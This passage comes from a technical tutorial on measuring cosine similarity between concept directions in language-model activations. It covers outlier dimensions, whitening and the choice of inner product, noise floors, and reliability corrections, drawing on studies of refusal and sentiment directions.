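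Isotropy in this sense does not rule out outlier dimensions. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found 36 coordinates in the last layer of Pythia-12B with extreme values for at least half of all inputs. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) connects anisotropy to word frequency and training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, it found that the embeddings of frequent tokens move less during later training than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1. Anisotropy differs between models, layers and positions, so researchers need to measure it wherever they compare directions.

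### When no cosine can beat the baseline

The covariance-matched baseline is meant to account for uneven spread, but large coordinates can make it useless. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) encountered this problem in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, while studying how models represent refusal and moral judgment. The table gives the results for activations at *content positions*, the tokens that carry the text of a request.

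| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance held by the largest coordinate | 59% | 32% | 1.4% |
| 95th percentile of the absolute cosine between covariance-matched random directions | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Participation ratio | 1.0 | 1.5 | 43 |
| Participation ratio after scaling each coordinate | 39 | 89 | 94 |

In Qwen, the mean-difference directions for ethics and morality had an absolute cosine of 0.90, but one in twenty pairs of random directions with the same covariance exceeds 0.995. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the model treats the two as nearly the same concept. It isn't evidence that the concepts are unrelated either, because even a genuine match would need an absolute cosine above 0.995 to pass a test at the 5% level.

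The participation ratios suggest that the problem involves more than one coordinate. If Qwen's largest coordinate, with 59% of the variance, varied independently of the others, the participation ratio would be between 1.9 and 2.9. A ratio of 1.0 means that nearly all the variance lies along one line, so other coordinates must vary with the largest one, provided both figures describe the same activations. In Llama, the same reasoning implies that the main line holds at least two thirds of the variance, about twice as much as the largest coordinate. Removing that coordinate alone would leave much of the variance along the line.

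The effect also depends on token position. Llama's large coordinate dominates at content positions, but not at the control token just before the assistant's reply, where Reblitz-Richardson measured the refusal direction. At that token, the covariance-matched null was 0.148, and scaling every coordinate lowered it only to 0.114. A coordinate's share of the variance over a whole text can therefore differ from its share at the one token where a study computes its directions.

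That control token has a different problem, which a *positive control*, a case where the test should find a similarity, revealed. Reblitz-Richardson took mean-difference directions from several moral datasets and measured how much of each one's length lay in the three-dimensional subspace spanned by the other moral directions. In OLMo-3 the values were 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, 0.557. Because the test did not distinguish even moral directions from random ones, a low value for refusal would not have shown that refusal lies outside the moral subspace.

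The null was high at this token because the activations vary in few dimensions there, not because of outliers. The largest coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance, and scaling lowered the null only to 0.52. The participation ratio was 14.7, compared with 40 or more at content positions. A random direction in about 15 dimensions typically has √(3/14.7), or 0.45, of its length in a three-dimensional subspace like that of the moral directions. The participation ratio was similarly low at this token in all four models tested, but in one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, the positive control passed, at 0.53 against a null of 0.48. A low participation ratio is therefore a reason to run a positive control, but does not by itself invalidate a position.

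Reblitz-Richardson considers the direct cosine between two directions to be usable at this token. The refusal and judgment directions in OLMo-3 had an absolute cosine of at most 0.10, against a null of 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation, but unrelated directions would have a cosine this low about a third of the time, so the result does not show that the model actively separates them. The study demonstrates each failure in only one or two models, all within a single research programme, so it is unknown how common these failures are elsewhere.

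### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have several ways to limit the influence of large coordinates, and these can give very different results. The last column shows the result of each method for the directions (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1).

| Remedy | What it does | What it assumes | Cosine in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | Subtracts the mean activation | The distortion is the same for all activations | 0.9 |
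| Scaling | Divides each coordinate by its standard deviation | A change matters relative to how much the coordinate usually varies | 0.5 if the standard deviations are 3, 1 and 1 |
| Dropping coordinates | Removes those above a chosen share of the variance | They contain nothing relevant to the comparison | 0 |
| Excluding sink tokens | Leaves out tokens that attract attention regardless of content, such as the first token | The extreme values occur only at tokens one can identify | 0 if these tokens caused the shared coordinate, otherwise 0.9 |

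Centering has no effect on a mean-difference direction, though it can help when comparing individual activations. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several remedies by comparing cosines between words with human similarity ratings. Centering improved the match in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates with exceptionally high variance still determined the result. Combining centering with scaling worked best overall. Removing the top seven principal components generally worked but failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Replacing each coordinate by its rank within the vector improved the match in every layer, although often by less. These tests measured word similarity, so they don't establish which method is best for concept directions.

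The result of scaling depends on which tokens are used to compute the standard deviation. In the earlier example, a coordinate that is 300 at 2.5% of tokens and 0 elsewhere has a standard deviation of about 47. Dividing by 47 reduces the cosine from 0.9 to 0.004, but it also shrinks anything else the coordinate might encode at ordinary tokens. Reblitz-Richardson therefore excludes sink tokens when computing standard deviations, and uses activations from the same format and position as the comparison. Another drawback is that scaling enlarges coordinates that barely vary and can even out differences in scale that the model uses.

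As a second check, Reblitz-Richardson removed every coordinate with more than 5% of the variance. In one comparison, this led to the opposite conclusion from scaling. After scaling, 0.20 of the refusal direction's length lay in the moral subspace, compared with 0.10 for control directions. After the large coordinates were removed, the refusal direction's value was 0.21, but the controls had risen to between 0.45 and 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that such activations are too degenerate for any correction to the baseline and that the comparison should use a different prompt format or token position. Corrections can also change the results of cosine-based tests for social bias. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026), more than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance after full whitening.

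The main objection to removing or shrinking large coordinates is that the model may need them. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero and found that those dominating the cosine in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had almost no influence on the models' predictions. Macocco and colleagues set all last-layer outlier dimensions to zero at once in larger, newer models and got a different result. In Llama-3-8B, removing 12 outlier dimensions reduced accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.2% to 41.8%. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing 38 reduced it from 49.9% to 32.2%. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. However, two of the eight models, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, lost less than half a percentage point when their outlier dimensions were removed.

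In most of these models, the outlier dimensions raise the probability of frequent tokens such as "the" and "in". Without them, Llama's predictions included about 12,000 distinct tokens instead of 8,000. Macocco and colleagues distinguish outlier dimensions from *massive activations*, which are larger, occur only at particular tokens or positions, and are most prominent in the middle layers. Excluding sink tokens can therefore remove massive activations, but not outlier dimensions that are large for most inputs.

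A more general objection to making activations isotropic comes from *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024), which argues that isotropy conflicts with the clustering that helps a linear classifier separate classes. The paper leaves open what happens in models trained to convergence and tested on new data. Some unevenness may therefore be part of how a model represents a concept. The per-coordinate terms show whether two directions agree mainly on one outlier dimension, but determining whether that agreement matters to the model's output requires intervening on that coordinate.

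## Does the cosine depend on the choice of coordinates?

Changing the coordinates of a network's activations can change the cosines between its directions, even when the later weights are adjusted so that the network computes the same function. For example, *u* = (1, 1) and *v* = (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Suppose the next layer scores each activation by taking its dot product with the weights (2, 3), so *u* gets a score of 5. If we divide the second coordinate of every activation by 10 and multiply the second weight by 10, *u* becomes (1, 0.1), the weights become (2, 30), and the score is still 5. But *v* becomes (1, −0.1), so the cosine between *u* and *v* is now 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98.

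Any invertible matrix *D* can play this role. If *Dh* replaces each activation *h*, and *WD*⁻¹ replaces the next weight matrix *W*, the product stays the same:

$$(WD^{-1})(Dh) = Wh$$

The dot product of *Du* and *Dv* is *u*ᵀ*Gv*, where *G* = *D*ᵀ*D*. If ⟨*u*, *v*⟩ stands for this number, the cosine in the new coordinates is

$$\cos_G(u,v) = \frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle u, u\rangle\,\langle v, v\rangle}}$$

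⟨*u*, *v*⟩ is an *inner product*, a generalised dot product. When *G* is the identity matrix, it gives the ordinary, or Euclidean, cosine. In the example, *G* has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal, so the square of the second coordinate counts one hundredth as much as the square of the first.

If two vectors lie on the same line, their cosine is 1 or −1 under every *G*. For any other pair, the cosine can take any value between −1 and 1, depending on *G*. A perfect match between two directions therefore holds in all coordinates, but studies of stability nearly always find partial matches, whose cosines depend on the coordinates.

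### How much freedom does a trained model have?

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, uses the physics term *gauge freedom* for changes of coordinates that do not change the function a network computes. Cain argues that researchers should either use measures that these changes do not affect or say which coordinates they have chosen. To measure the effect, Cain trained a small network to recognise digits, applied an invertible matrix to its hidden activations and built the inverse into the classifier. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network trained on photographs, the average change was 0.05. In both networks, only about eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same.

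Cain put these matrices in by hand, so the experiments do not show that training leaves the choice of coordinates undetermined. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyses a model in which training can do this. The model is a recommender system that gives each user and each item a vector, and predicts from their dot product whether the user will choose the item. One common training objective penalises only the size of the combined predictions. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 for all users and dividing it by 10 for all items does not change that objective, but it can change the cosines between items, so those cosines are arbitrary. In the extreme case where the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one equally good solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

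A second objective penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, much like weight decay in deep learning. Its solutions can differ only by a rotation, which doesn't change cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of how similar two items are.

Transformers have some of this freedom built in. Attention scores come from the dot product of a *query* vector at one token and a *key* vector at another, so doubling a coordinate in all queries and halving it in all keys leaves the scores unchanged. Yao and colleagues show that ordinary dot-product attention allows any invertible change to the keys, as long as the queries change to compensate. Rotary position encoding, a common way of representing token positions, reduces this freedom but does not remove it. The cosine between two keys can therefore differ between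 sets of weights that compute the same function. These changes do not affect the residual stream, where researchers usually measure concept directions.

The cosine between a language model's output vectors can also change without affecting its predictions. The model takes the dot product of its final activation with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same vector to all the output vectors raises every score by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) gives an example with the output vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), whose cosine is 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to every output vector changes the cosine to −1, and adding (−1.25, −0.25) instead changes it to 1, but the probabilities are the same in all three cases.

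Subtracting the mean output vector removes this ambiguity, but the cosine still doesn't predict the probabilities. In another of Nielsen's examples, two labels with a cosine of 0.8 can never tie for the highest probability, while two with a cosine of −0.6 can.

Adding the same vector to every output vector doesn't change the differences between them, such as *queen* minus *king*. Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, prove that the cosines between all such differences determine which rankings of the tokens a model can produce. An individual cosine can still change while the model's probabilities stay the same, because applying an invertible matrix to the output vectors can change the cosine, and adjusting the final activations to compensate preserves the probabilities.

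### What each inner product makes orthogonal

| Choice | *G* | Which directions are orthogonal | Why researchers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Identity | Those with a dot product of 0 in the model's own coordinates | It matches the lengths and angles of the vectors that layers add |
| Whitened | Inverse covariance of the activations, Σ⁻¹ | Those whose readouts, Σ⁻¹*u* and Σ⁻¹*v*, give uncorrelated scores | It keeps a few high-variance directions from dominating |
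| Causal | Inverse covariance of the output vectors | Those of concepts that can vary independently, if certain assumptions hold | It ties angles to meaning |

*Whitening* changes the coordinates so that activations have the same variance in every direction. A difference of 1 in the original coordinates then counts for more in directions where activations originally varied less. In the opening example, the whitened cosine is 0.98 if the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the second has ten times the standard deviation of the first.

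This formula is for differences between activations. For probe weights, the whitened cosine uses Σ in place of Σ⁻¹, because a weight has to grow when its coordinate shrinks to keep the probe's score the same. The whitened cosine then equals the correlation between the two probes' scores over the activations.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) introduced the causal inner product in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can change without the other. Language and gender are separable, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. Park and colleagues want separable concepts to be orthogonal because the same inner product then converts a direction between output vectors into a steering direction that does not change separable concepts.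 When they steered LLaMA-2 from male to female with such a direction, "queen" became more likely relative to "king", but the capitalised "King" did not become more likely relative to "king".

To find such an inner product, they assume that the values of any two separable concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that the word is French, for example, should not help to guess its gender. Under this assumption, the inverse covariance of the output vectors is a valid choice, but so are many others, because one parameter per dimension remains free. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for setting these parameters. Their theory also covers only the output vectors and the final activations, not the layers in between. For differences between final activations, the inner product uses the covariance of the output vectors instead of its inverse, as Nguyen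 and Leng (2025) write in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts and found that most pairs were nearly orthogonal, with exceptions mainly among related concepts. The near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence, because after whitening, differences between random words spread about evenly over thousands of dimensions, so two unrelated directions have a cosine close to 0 whatever they represent. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports the same orthogonality almost everywhere, including where it should not occur.

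*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the causal inner product to 28 contrasts between pairs of languages. Whitening can make directions nearly orthogonal, so the paper concentrates on the contrasts that overlap, which are more informative and tend to involve related languages.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the covariance of the output vectors helps to transfer concept directions from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real covariance beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time, while whitening with a fake covariance, which had the same variances along random directions, beat it 51.0% of the time. But their method uses the inverse covariance, which is the right weighting for output vectors but not for activations. Most directions in the study came from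 activations, and if the transferred ones did too, the result is only weak evidence about the causal inner product.

### The case for the ordinary cosine

The residual stream's design gives some support to the Euclidean choice. All layers share the stream, so a change of coordinates would have to be the same at every layer. This is a reason to use one inner product at every depth, but it does not determine which one, because every linear change of coordinates *D* preserves addition: *D*(*a* + *b*) = *Da* + *Db*.

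Normalisation narrows the choice of coordinates much further. Most current transformers divide the activation by a multiple of its Euclidean length before an attention or feed-forward step. The activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. If the second coordinate shrinks tenfold, their lengths become 3.03 and 4.01, so normalisation rescales them by different factors, and no fixed weight matrix can correct for this. Rotations and uniform scaling avoid this problem, and they also leave cosines unchanged. Coordinate changes that alter cosines in the residual stream therefore generally alter the model's function too.

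This argument applies only up to the normalisation step. Many models next multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, and doubling that factor while halving the weights that follow leaves the model's output unchanged. The scales of the multiplied coordinates are therefore as arbitrary as those in the recommender system, and this applies to the final activations and output vectors too.

Steering is another reason to use the Euclidean cosine. If *u* and *v* have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, adding *u* to an activation moves it 0.6 units along *v* and 0.8 units at right angles to *v*. A whitened cosine doesn't have this interpretation. Fixing the length of a steering vector also relies on Euclidean length. Yao and colleagues note that one popular steering method gives the vectors for different behaviours the same length but doesn't adjust it for the layer. Activations grow with depth, so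 the same length is a smaller relative change in a later layer.

These arguments imply that the ordinary cosine is a well-defined property of a trained model's residual stream. It does not measure importance, however, since a small difference along one direction may affect later layers strongly while a large difference along another has no effect. Yao and colleagues also point out that a geometric fact about one set of weights supports a general claim only if it recurs in other training runs.

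### Whitened cosines and regularisation

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) computed both ordinary and whitened cosines between probes trained on ten truthfulness datasets at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. They compared each probe with the one trained on another dataset, using that other dataset's covariance for the whitened cosine, and tested how well each cosine predicted the first probe's AUROC on the other dataset. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

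| Probes | Variation in AUROC explained by the ordinary cosine | By the whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 44% | 98% |
| Gender classification | 72% | 98% |
| General language benchmarks | 6% | 94% |

The whitened cosine has an advantage here because it measures, on data from the new task, how closely the first probe's scores match those of a probe trained for that task. It also depends on which covariance is used. When Ying and colleagues replaced the total covariance for the truthfulness data with the within-class covariance, the share explained fell from 98% to 83%.

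For probes, directions with little variance hardly affect the whitened cosine. For mean-difference directions, they affect it most, because the formula uses the inverse of the covariance. These small variances are also the hardest to estimate, and with fewer texts than dimensions many of the estimates are exactly 0, so the inverse does not exist. The usual solution is to add a small constant τ, called a *ridge*, to the variance in every direction:

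$$G = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}$$

A direction with variance λ then has a weight of 1/(λ + τ). If τ is tiny, this is nearly full whitening. If τ is much larger than all the variances, the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to the ordinary cosine. For *u* = (1, 1) and *v* = (1, −1), with variances of 1 and 100, the whitened cosine is 0.98 without a ridge, 0.82 with τ = 10, 0.33 with τ = 100 and 0.05 with τ = 1,000.

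The choice of coordinates matters in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studies why training on harmless reasoning problems can make a model less safe. The researchers compared a direction for correct reasoning with one for refusing harmful requests in two Qwen2.5 models. The whitened cosine between the two directions was negative from layer 10 onwards in the smaller model and from layer 4 onwards in the larger one, where it reached −0.75. They interpret the negative cosine as a conflict between reasoning and safety.

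They estimated each covariance from 600 activations and used a ridge of 0.001. The larger model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, but a sample of 600 can show variance in at most 599 of them. In the other 2,985, the estimated variance is 0, so whitening multiplies squared length by 1,000, compared with about 1 where the variance is 1. Suppose 99% of a concept direction's squared length lies where the variance is 1, and 1% lies in the unsampled dimensions. After whitening, that 1% becomes 91% of the squared length, but only 10% with a ridge of 0.1. The reported cosines may therefore depend heavily on small parts of the two directions that the 600 activations didn't sample. Repeating the calculation with several ridges, and reporting the ordinary cosine alongside, would show how large this effect is.

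Comparing directions across layers or models also requires choosing a covariance, because each layer or model has its own. Whitening each direction with the covariance of its own layer or model puts the two in different coordinates, so the result is not a cosine under any single *G*. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) avoids this when comparing a model with its successor by dividing both models' activations by the original model's standard deviations. The paper does not interpret the unscaled cosines, which ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across different splits of the data for a single model.

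## How much of a low cosine is sampling noise?

A concept direction computed from example texts is an estimate. Another sample of texts would give a somewhat different vector, so two estimates of the same direction have a cosine below 1 even if the model has not changed. The cosine expected from sampling differences alone is called the *noise floor*, although it works as an upper limit. An observed cosine belongs on a scale from the chance level for unrelated directions to the noise floor, rather than to 1.

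### Deriving the noise floor

Suppose the activations in each class scatter around the class mean with a standard deviation of σ in each of *d* coordinates. Let *v* be the true difference between the class means, and let *r* be its length in units of σ. Two researchers each estimate *v* from their own *n* examples per class.

1. Each estimate is *v* plus an error. The mean of *n* activations has an error variance of σ²/*n* in each coordinate, so the difference between two means has 2σ²/*n*.
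2. The two researchers' errors are independent and average to zero, so they add nothing to the dot product on average. The dot product averages *r*²σ².
3. The errors do make each estimate longer. Its squared length averages *r*²σ² + 2*d*σ²/*n*.

Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives the approximate expected cosine:

$$E[\cos] \approx \frac{r^2}{r^2 + 2d/n} = \frac{1}{1 + 2/k}, \qquad k = \frac{n r^2}{d}$$

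With *d* = 4,096, *n* = 100 and *r* = 10, *k* is 2.44, and two estimates of an unchanged direction have an expected cosine of only about 0.55, which corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees. Raising the expected cosine to 0.95 would take about 1,560 examples per class. If a researcher instead splits one sample into halves, each half has *n*/2 examples per class, so the expected cosine between the two estimates is 1/(1 + 4/*k*), or 0.38 in this example.

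Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared the formula for halves with simulations in eleven settings and found errors of at most 0.0015. The formula also holds approximately when the coordinates have unequal variances, if σ² is their average. The number of dimensions affects the spread around the expected value more than the expected value itself. In Varshney's simulations, the standard deviation was 0.014 for a floor of 0.22 in 4,096 dimensions with equal variance, and 0.12 for a floor of 0.16 in 64 dimensions. Real activations often have a low effective dimension, so a single split can be misleading.

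With matched pairs, the noise comes from variation in the differences between the pairs' members. If a share *s* of a typical difference's squared length lies along the common direction, the floor for *n* pairs is about 1/(1 + (1 − *s*)/(*sn*)). In the sentiment study by Du and colleagues, *s* was 17% to 30%. With 100 events on each side, the floor would be 0.95 to 0.98, close to the reported cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. Noise alone could therefore explain why those cosines are slightly below 1.

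### How high is the floor in real models?

Varshney measured the separation between harmful requests and ordinary instructions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per class and 1,536 coordinates, and found that it was 33 to 61 standard deviations across six layers. The expected cosines between directions from the two halves of the sample were 0.978 to 0.994, and the measured cosines were within 0.0008 of these. By the formula, directions from two full samples of 256 prompts per class would have a cosine of 0.989 to 0.997.

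These separations may be unusually large, since the two classes came from different datasets and differ in more than harmfulness. Estimating *r* requires a correction, because noise lengthens the estimated direction. With 2,048 coordinates and 256 examples per class, the noise adds 2*d*/*n* = 16 to *r*², so a true separation of 3 is estimated as about 5, and one of 0.5 as about 4. Subtracting 2*d*/*n* removes most of this error, but the estimate remains imprecise when the separation is small.

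*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) measured the floor for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, and the researchers computed mean-difference directions in three model families. The table gives the range of the three models' medians.

| Stories per side in each estimate | How the researchers drew them | Cosine between separate estimates |
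|---|---|---|
| 8 | each side independently | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | each side independently | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 | matched pairs | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500 | matched pairs | 0.994–0.995 |

The formula fits these results well. Using 16 times as many stories should divide the noise term 2/*k* by 16, raising cosines of 0.39–0.47 to 0.91–0.93. For 250 independently drawn stories, the formula predicts only 0.95–0.97, so the matched design seems to have cut the noise to about a quarter of what independent stories would produce. The two stories in a pair share a setup, genre and language, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the effect of these shared features.

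A direction needs far fewer examples to classify well than to become stable. With eight stories per side, the directions separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. Some concepts also need more examples than others, so a sample size that worked for one may be too small for another. Directions converged more slowly when the two sides used similar words, and truthfulness versus lying was among the slowest 5% in every model.

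### Split-half reliability and Spearman's correction

Researchers can measure the noise floor without knowing *r*. They divide the texts into two halves at random, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine. Repeating this with many random splits and averaging gives the *split-half reliability*, *R*½. The full sample is less noisy than its halves, so its reliability is higher. The Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other:

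$$R = \frac{2R_{1/2}}{1 + R_{1/2}}$$

In the running example, a split-half cosine of 0.38 becomes 0.55, the floor for two full samples.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) measured split-half reliability for sentiment in four models, using pleased and annoyed messages by native writers. Messages on the same topic were kept in the same half, so that agreement between halves could not come from shared topics. At the last token, the average cosine between halves was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. In the model with the lowest value for Yoruba, a probe still classified 62.5% of new messages correctly, against 50% by chance.

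Such differences in reliability can make a shared direction look language-specific. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this problem in 1904. Applied to directions, it divides the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$\cos_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_x R_y}}$$

*Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of yeast genes, explains that the correction is needed because independent errors cancel in the numerator of a correlation but not in the denominator. The paper deals with correlations, but the same is true of a cosine, where the errors cancel in the dot product but not in the vector lengths.

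Suppose two directions in the running example have an observed cosine of 0.44, and both have a reliability of 0.55. The corrected cosine is 0.44/0.55 = 0.80, so the true directions are about 37 degrees apart, although the estimated directions are 64 degrees apart. With the reliabilities that Said and colleagues report for English and Yoruba in the E4B version of Gemma 4, even identical true directions would have an expected cosine of only about 0.73.

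A vector with no sampling noise, such as one read directly from the model's weights, has a reliability of 1. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) similarly compares noisy brain recordings with a vision model's noise-free representation. The recordings had a split-half reliability of 0.578, or 0.732 for the full sample. Dividing the correlation by √0.732 raised it from 0.390 to 0.456.

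### When the correction breaks down

Correcting a correlation for noise gives an unstable result when it means dividing by a small, uncertain number. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80 and realistic noise. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10% exceeded 1, the maximum for a real correlation.

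In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) found the same problem when they correlated two measures of how difficult images are for a neural network to learn. With two training runs, the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value for 70 of 100 image classes. They also proved that, under fairly general conditions, the correction has infinite mean squared error if the estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Measuring the correlation and the reliabilities on separate runs does not prevent this.

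They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with 500 units, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, the method made no correction 87% of the time. Their significance test assumes that the units are independent, so it would not be valid with the coordinates of an activation as the units. For directions, the uncertainty has to be estimated by resampling the texts.

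The Yoruba direction in the smallest Gemma model, for example, had a split-half cosine of 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.30. The upper end of that interval gives a reliability of 0.46, while the lower end gives no usable reliability. A comparison with this direction therefore can't establish whether the concept is stable, and the right response is to collect more data.

### Noise that two estimates share

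Spearman's correction assumes independent errors, but researchers often compute both directions from the same texts. The errors then partly agree, which raises the cosine. If both directions have reliability *R* and their errors have a cosine of *c* on average, the expected cosine is

$$E[\cos] \approx R\cos\theta + (1-R)\,c$$

where *θ* is the true angle. Suppose the true cosine between a concept's directions at two layers is 0.3, and *R* is 0.55. With independent texts, the expected cosine is about 0.17. With the same texts at both layers and *c* = 0.9, it is 0.57. High values of *c* are plausible for nearby layers because the residual stream carries activations forward, along with whatever was unusual about the sample. Correcting 0.57 for reliability would give 1.04, which makes the error worse.

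Two other designs cause the same problem:

- **A shared comparison class.** If researchers subtract the same neutral mean from the means for two emotions, its error enters both directions. With equal sample sizes, directions made entirely of noise have an expected cosine of 0.5.
- **Overlapping samples.** If one sample contains the other, directions made entirely of noise have an expected cosine equal to the square root of the fraction they share. A direction from half of the texts has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction from all of them, even if the labels mean nothing.

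*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) measured how shared speakers affect the comparison. Kuli used recordings of ten speakers to compute directions for four emotions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Each direction was the mean activation for an emotion minus the mean for neutral speech. Kuli then computed each direction from one half of the speakers and compared it with the directions from the other half.

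At layer 24, separate estimates of the *angry* direction had a cosine of 0.65 with each other and 0.60 with *surprise*. For *happy*, the corresponding cosines were 0.60 and 0.59. Only *sad* was clearly distinct, with a cosine between its own estimates 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion. If *surprise* is about as reliable as *angry*, correcting for sampling noise raises the cosine between them from 0.60 to 0.60/0.65, or 0.92. The two directions may therefore be much more similar than the uncorrected cosine suggests.

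The steering results are consistent with this. Steering towards *sad* worked, but steering towards *angry* or *surprise* produced speech that an emotion classifier most often labelled as happy. Steering towards *angry* stopped working when Kuli completely removed the part these directions share, so that part isn't just noise.

Cosines between different emotions were about a third lower when the two directions came from separate speakers than when both used all ten. Kuli attributes this drop to speaker identity. However, splitting the speakers also halves the sample and, if it splits the neutral recordings too, removes the error that the two directions share from using the same recordings. Both would lower the cosine, so speaker identity may explain only part of the drop. The margins of 0.01 to 0.05 for the three similar emotions come from ten speakers and one model, and could easily change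 with other speakers.

Said and colleagues translated the Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then compared the resulting sentiment directions with the originals. In all 15 comparisons, the cosine was higher than Spearman's formula predicts for identical directions with independent errors. In one Hausa comparison, the cosine was 0.889 and the prediction was 0.814, so the corrected value would be 1.09. The translated messages kept the topics and peculiarities of the originals, so the high cosines don't independently confirm the direction.

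A direction can also be reliable because every half of the data has the same confound. In one model, the Yoruba sentiment directions from separate halves had a cosine of 0.94 at layer 2, but the sentiment direction had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. More data from the same source would not have revealed this confound, but data from another source can. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared directions computed from stories by two language models, the median cosine was about 0.87, compared with 0.994 for random halves of the mixed collection. The lower value reflects a systematic difference between the two models' stories, although directions from one model's stories still classified the other's almost perfectly.

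### "No movement detected" does not mean "preserved"

Varshney used the noise floor to test whether *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, changes the refusal direction. An earlier study had reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of a full-precision and a compressed model, but not how many prompts it used. Without the prompt count, nobody can tell how much of the 0.004 gap from a perfect match is noise, or how large a real change the noise could hide.

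Varshney computed the direction from 89 prompts per class in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and in simulated versions with 8-bit and 4-bit weights. Quantization might make the estimates noisier without changing the direction itself, so Varshney used the split-half cosine within each quantized model as the comparison value.

| Version | Cosine with full precision | Split-half cosine within the quantized model | Varshney's conclusion |
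|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (INT8) | 0.9999 | 0.9827 | no movement detected |
| 4-bit (INT4) | 0.9647 | 0.9803 | the direction rotated |

Varshney counts a direction as rotated if its cosine is more than two standard deviations below the split-half value. Across 200 random splits of the prompts for the 4-bit model, the standard deviation was 0.0052, so the threshold was 0.9699. The evidence for a rotation is stronger than this test suggests, because the two directions being compared came from the same prompts and each used twice as many prompts as a split half did, both of which should raise their cosine.

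The same features make the test insensitive to small changes. At 8 bits, the cosine of 0.9999 is far above the split-half value because the two directions share almost all their sampling error. In the 4-bit model, a direction could turn by up to 14 degrees before its cosine fell below the threshold. A result above the threshold therefore rules out only large rotations. Varshney recommends reporting "no detected movement" unless a study also runs an equivalence test to check whether any change is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

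These results come from one small model, one pair of datasets and simulated quantization of the weights, so they don't show how much 4-bit quantization rotates concept directions in general. A monitor could also fail even if its probe's direction is preserved, because quantization could shift all of the probe's scores past its threshold.

### A procedure for comparing two directions

Comparing directions from opposite halves of the data avoids most shared sampling error. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the directions at one layer from the first and second half of the texts, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ those at another layer. The corrected cosine is

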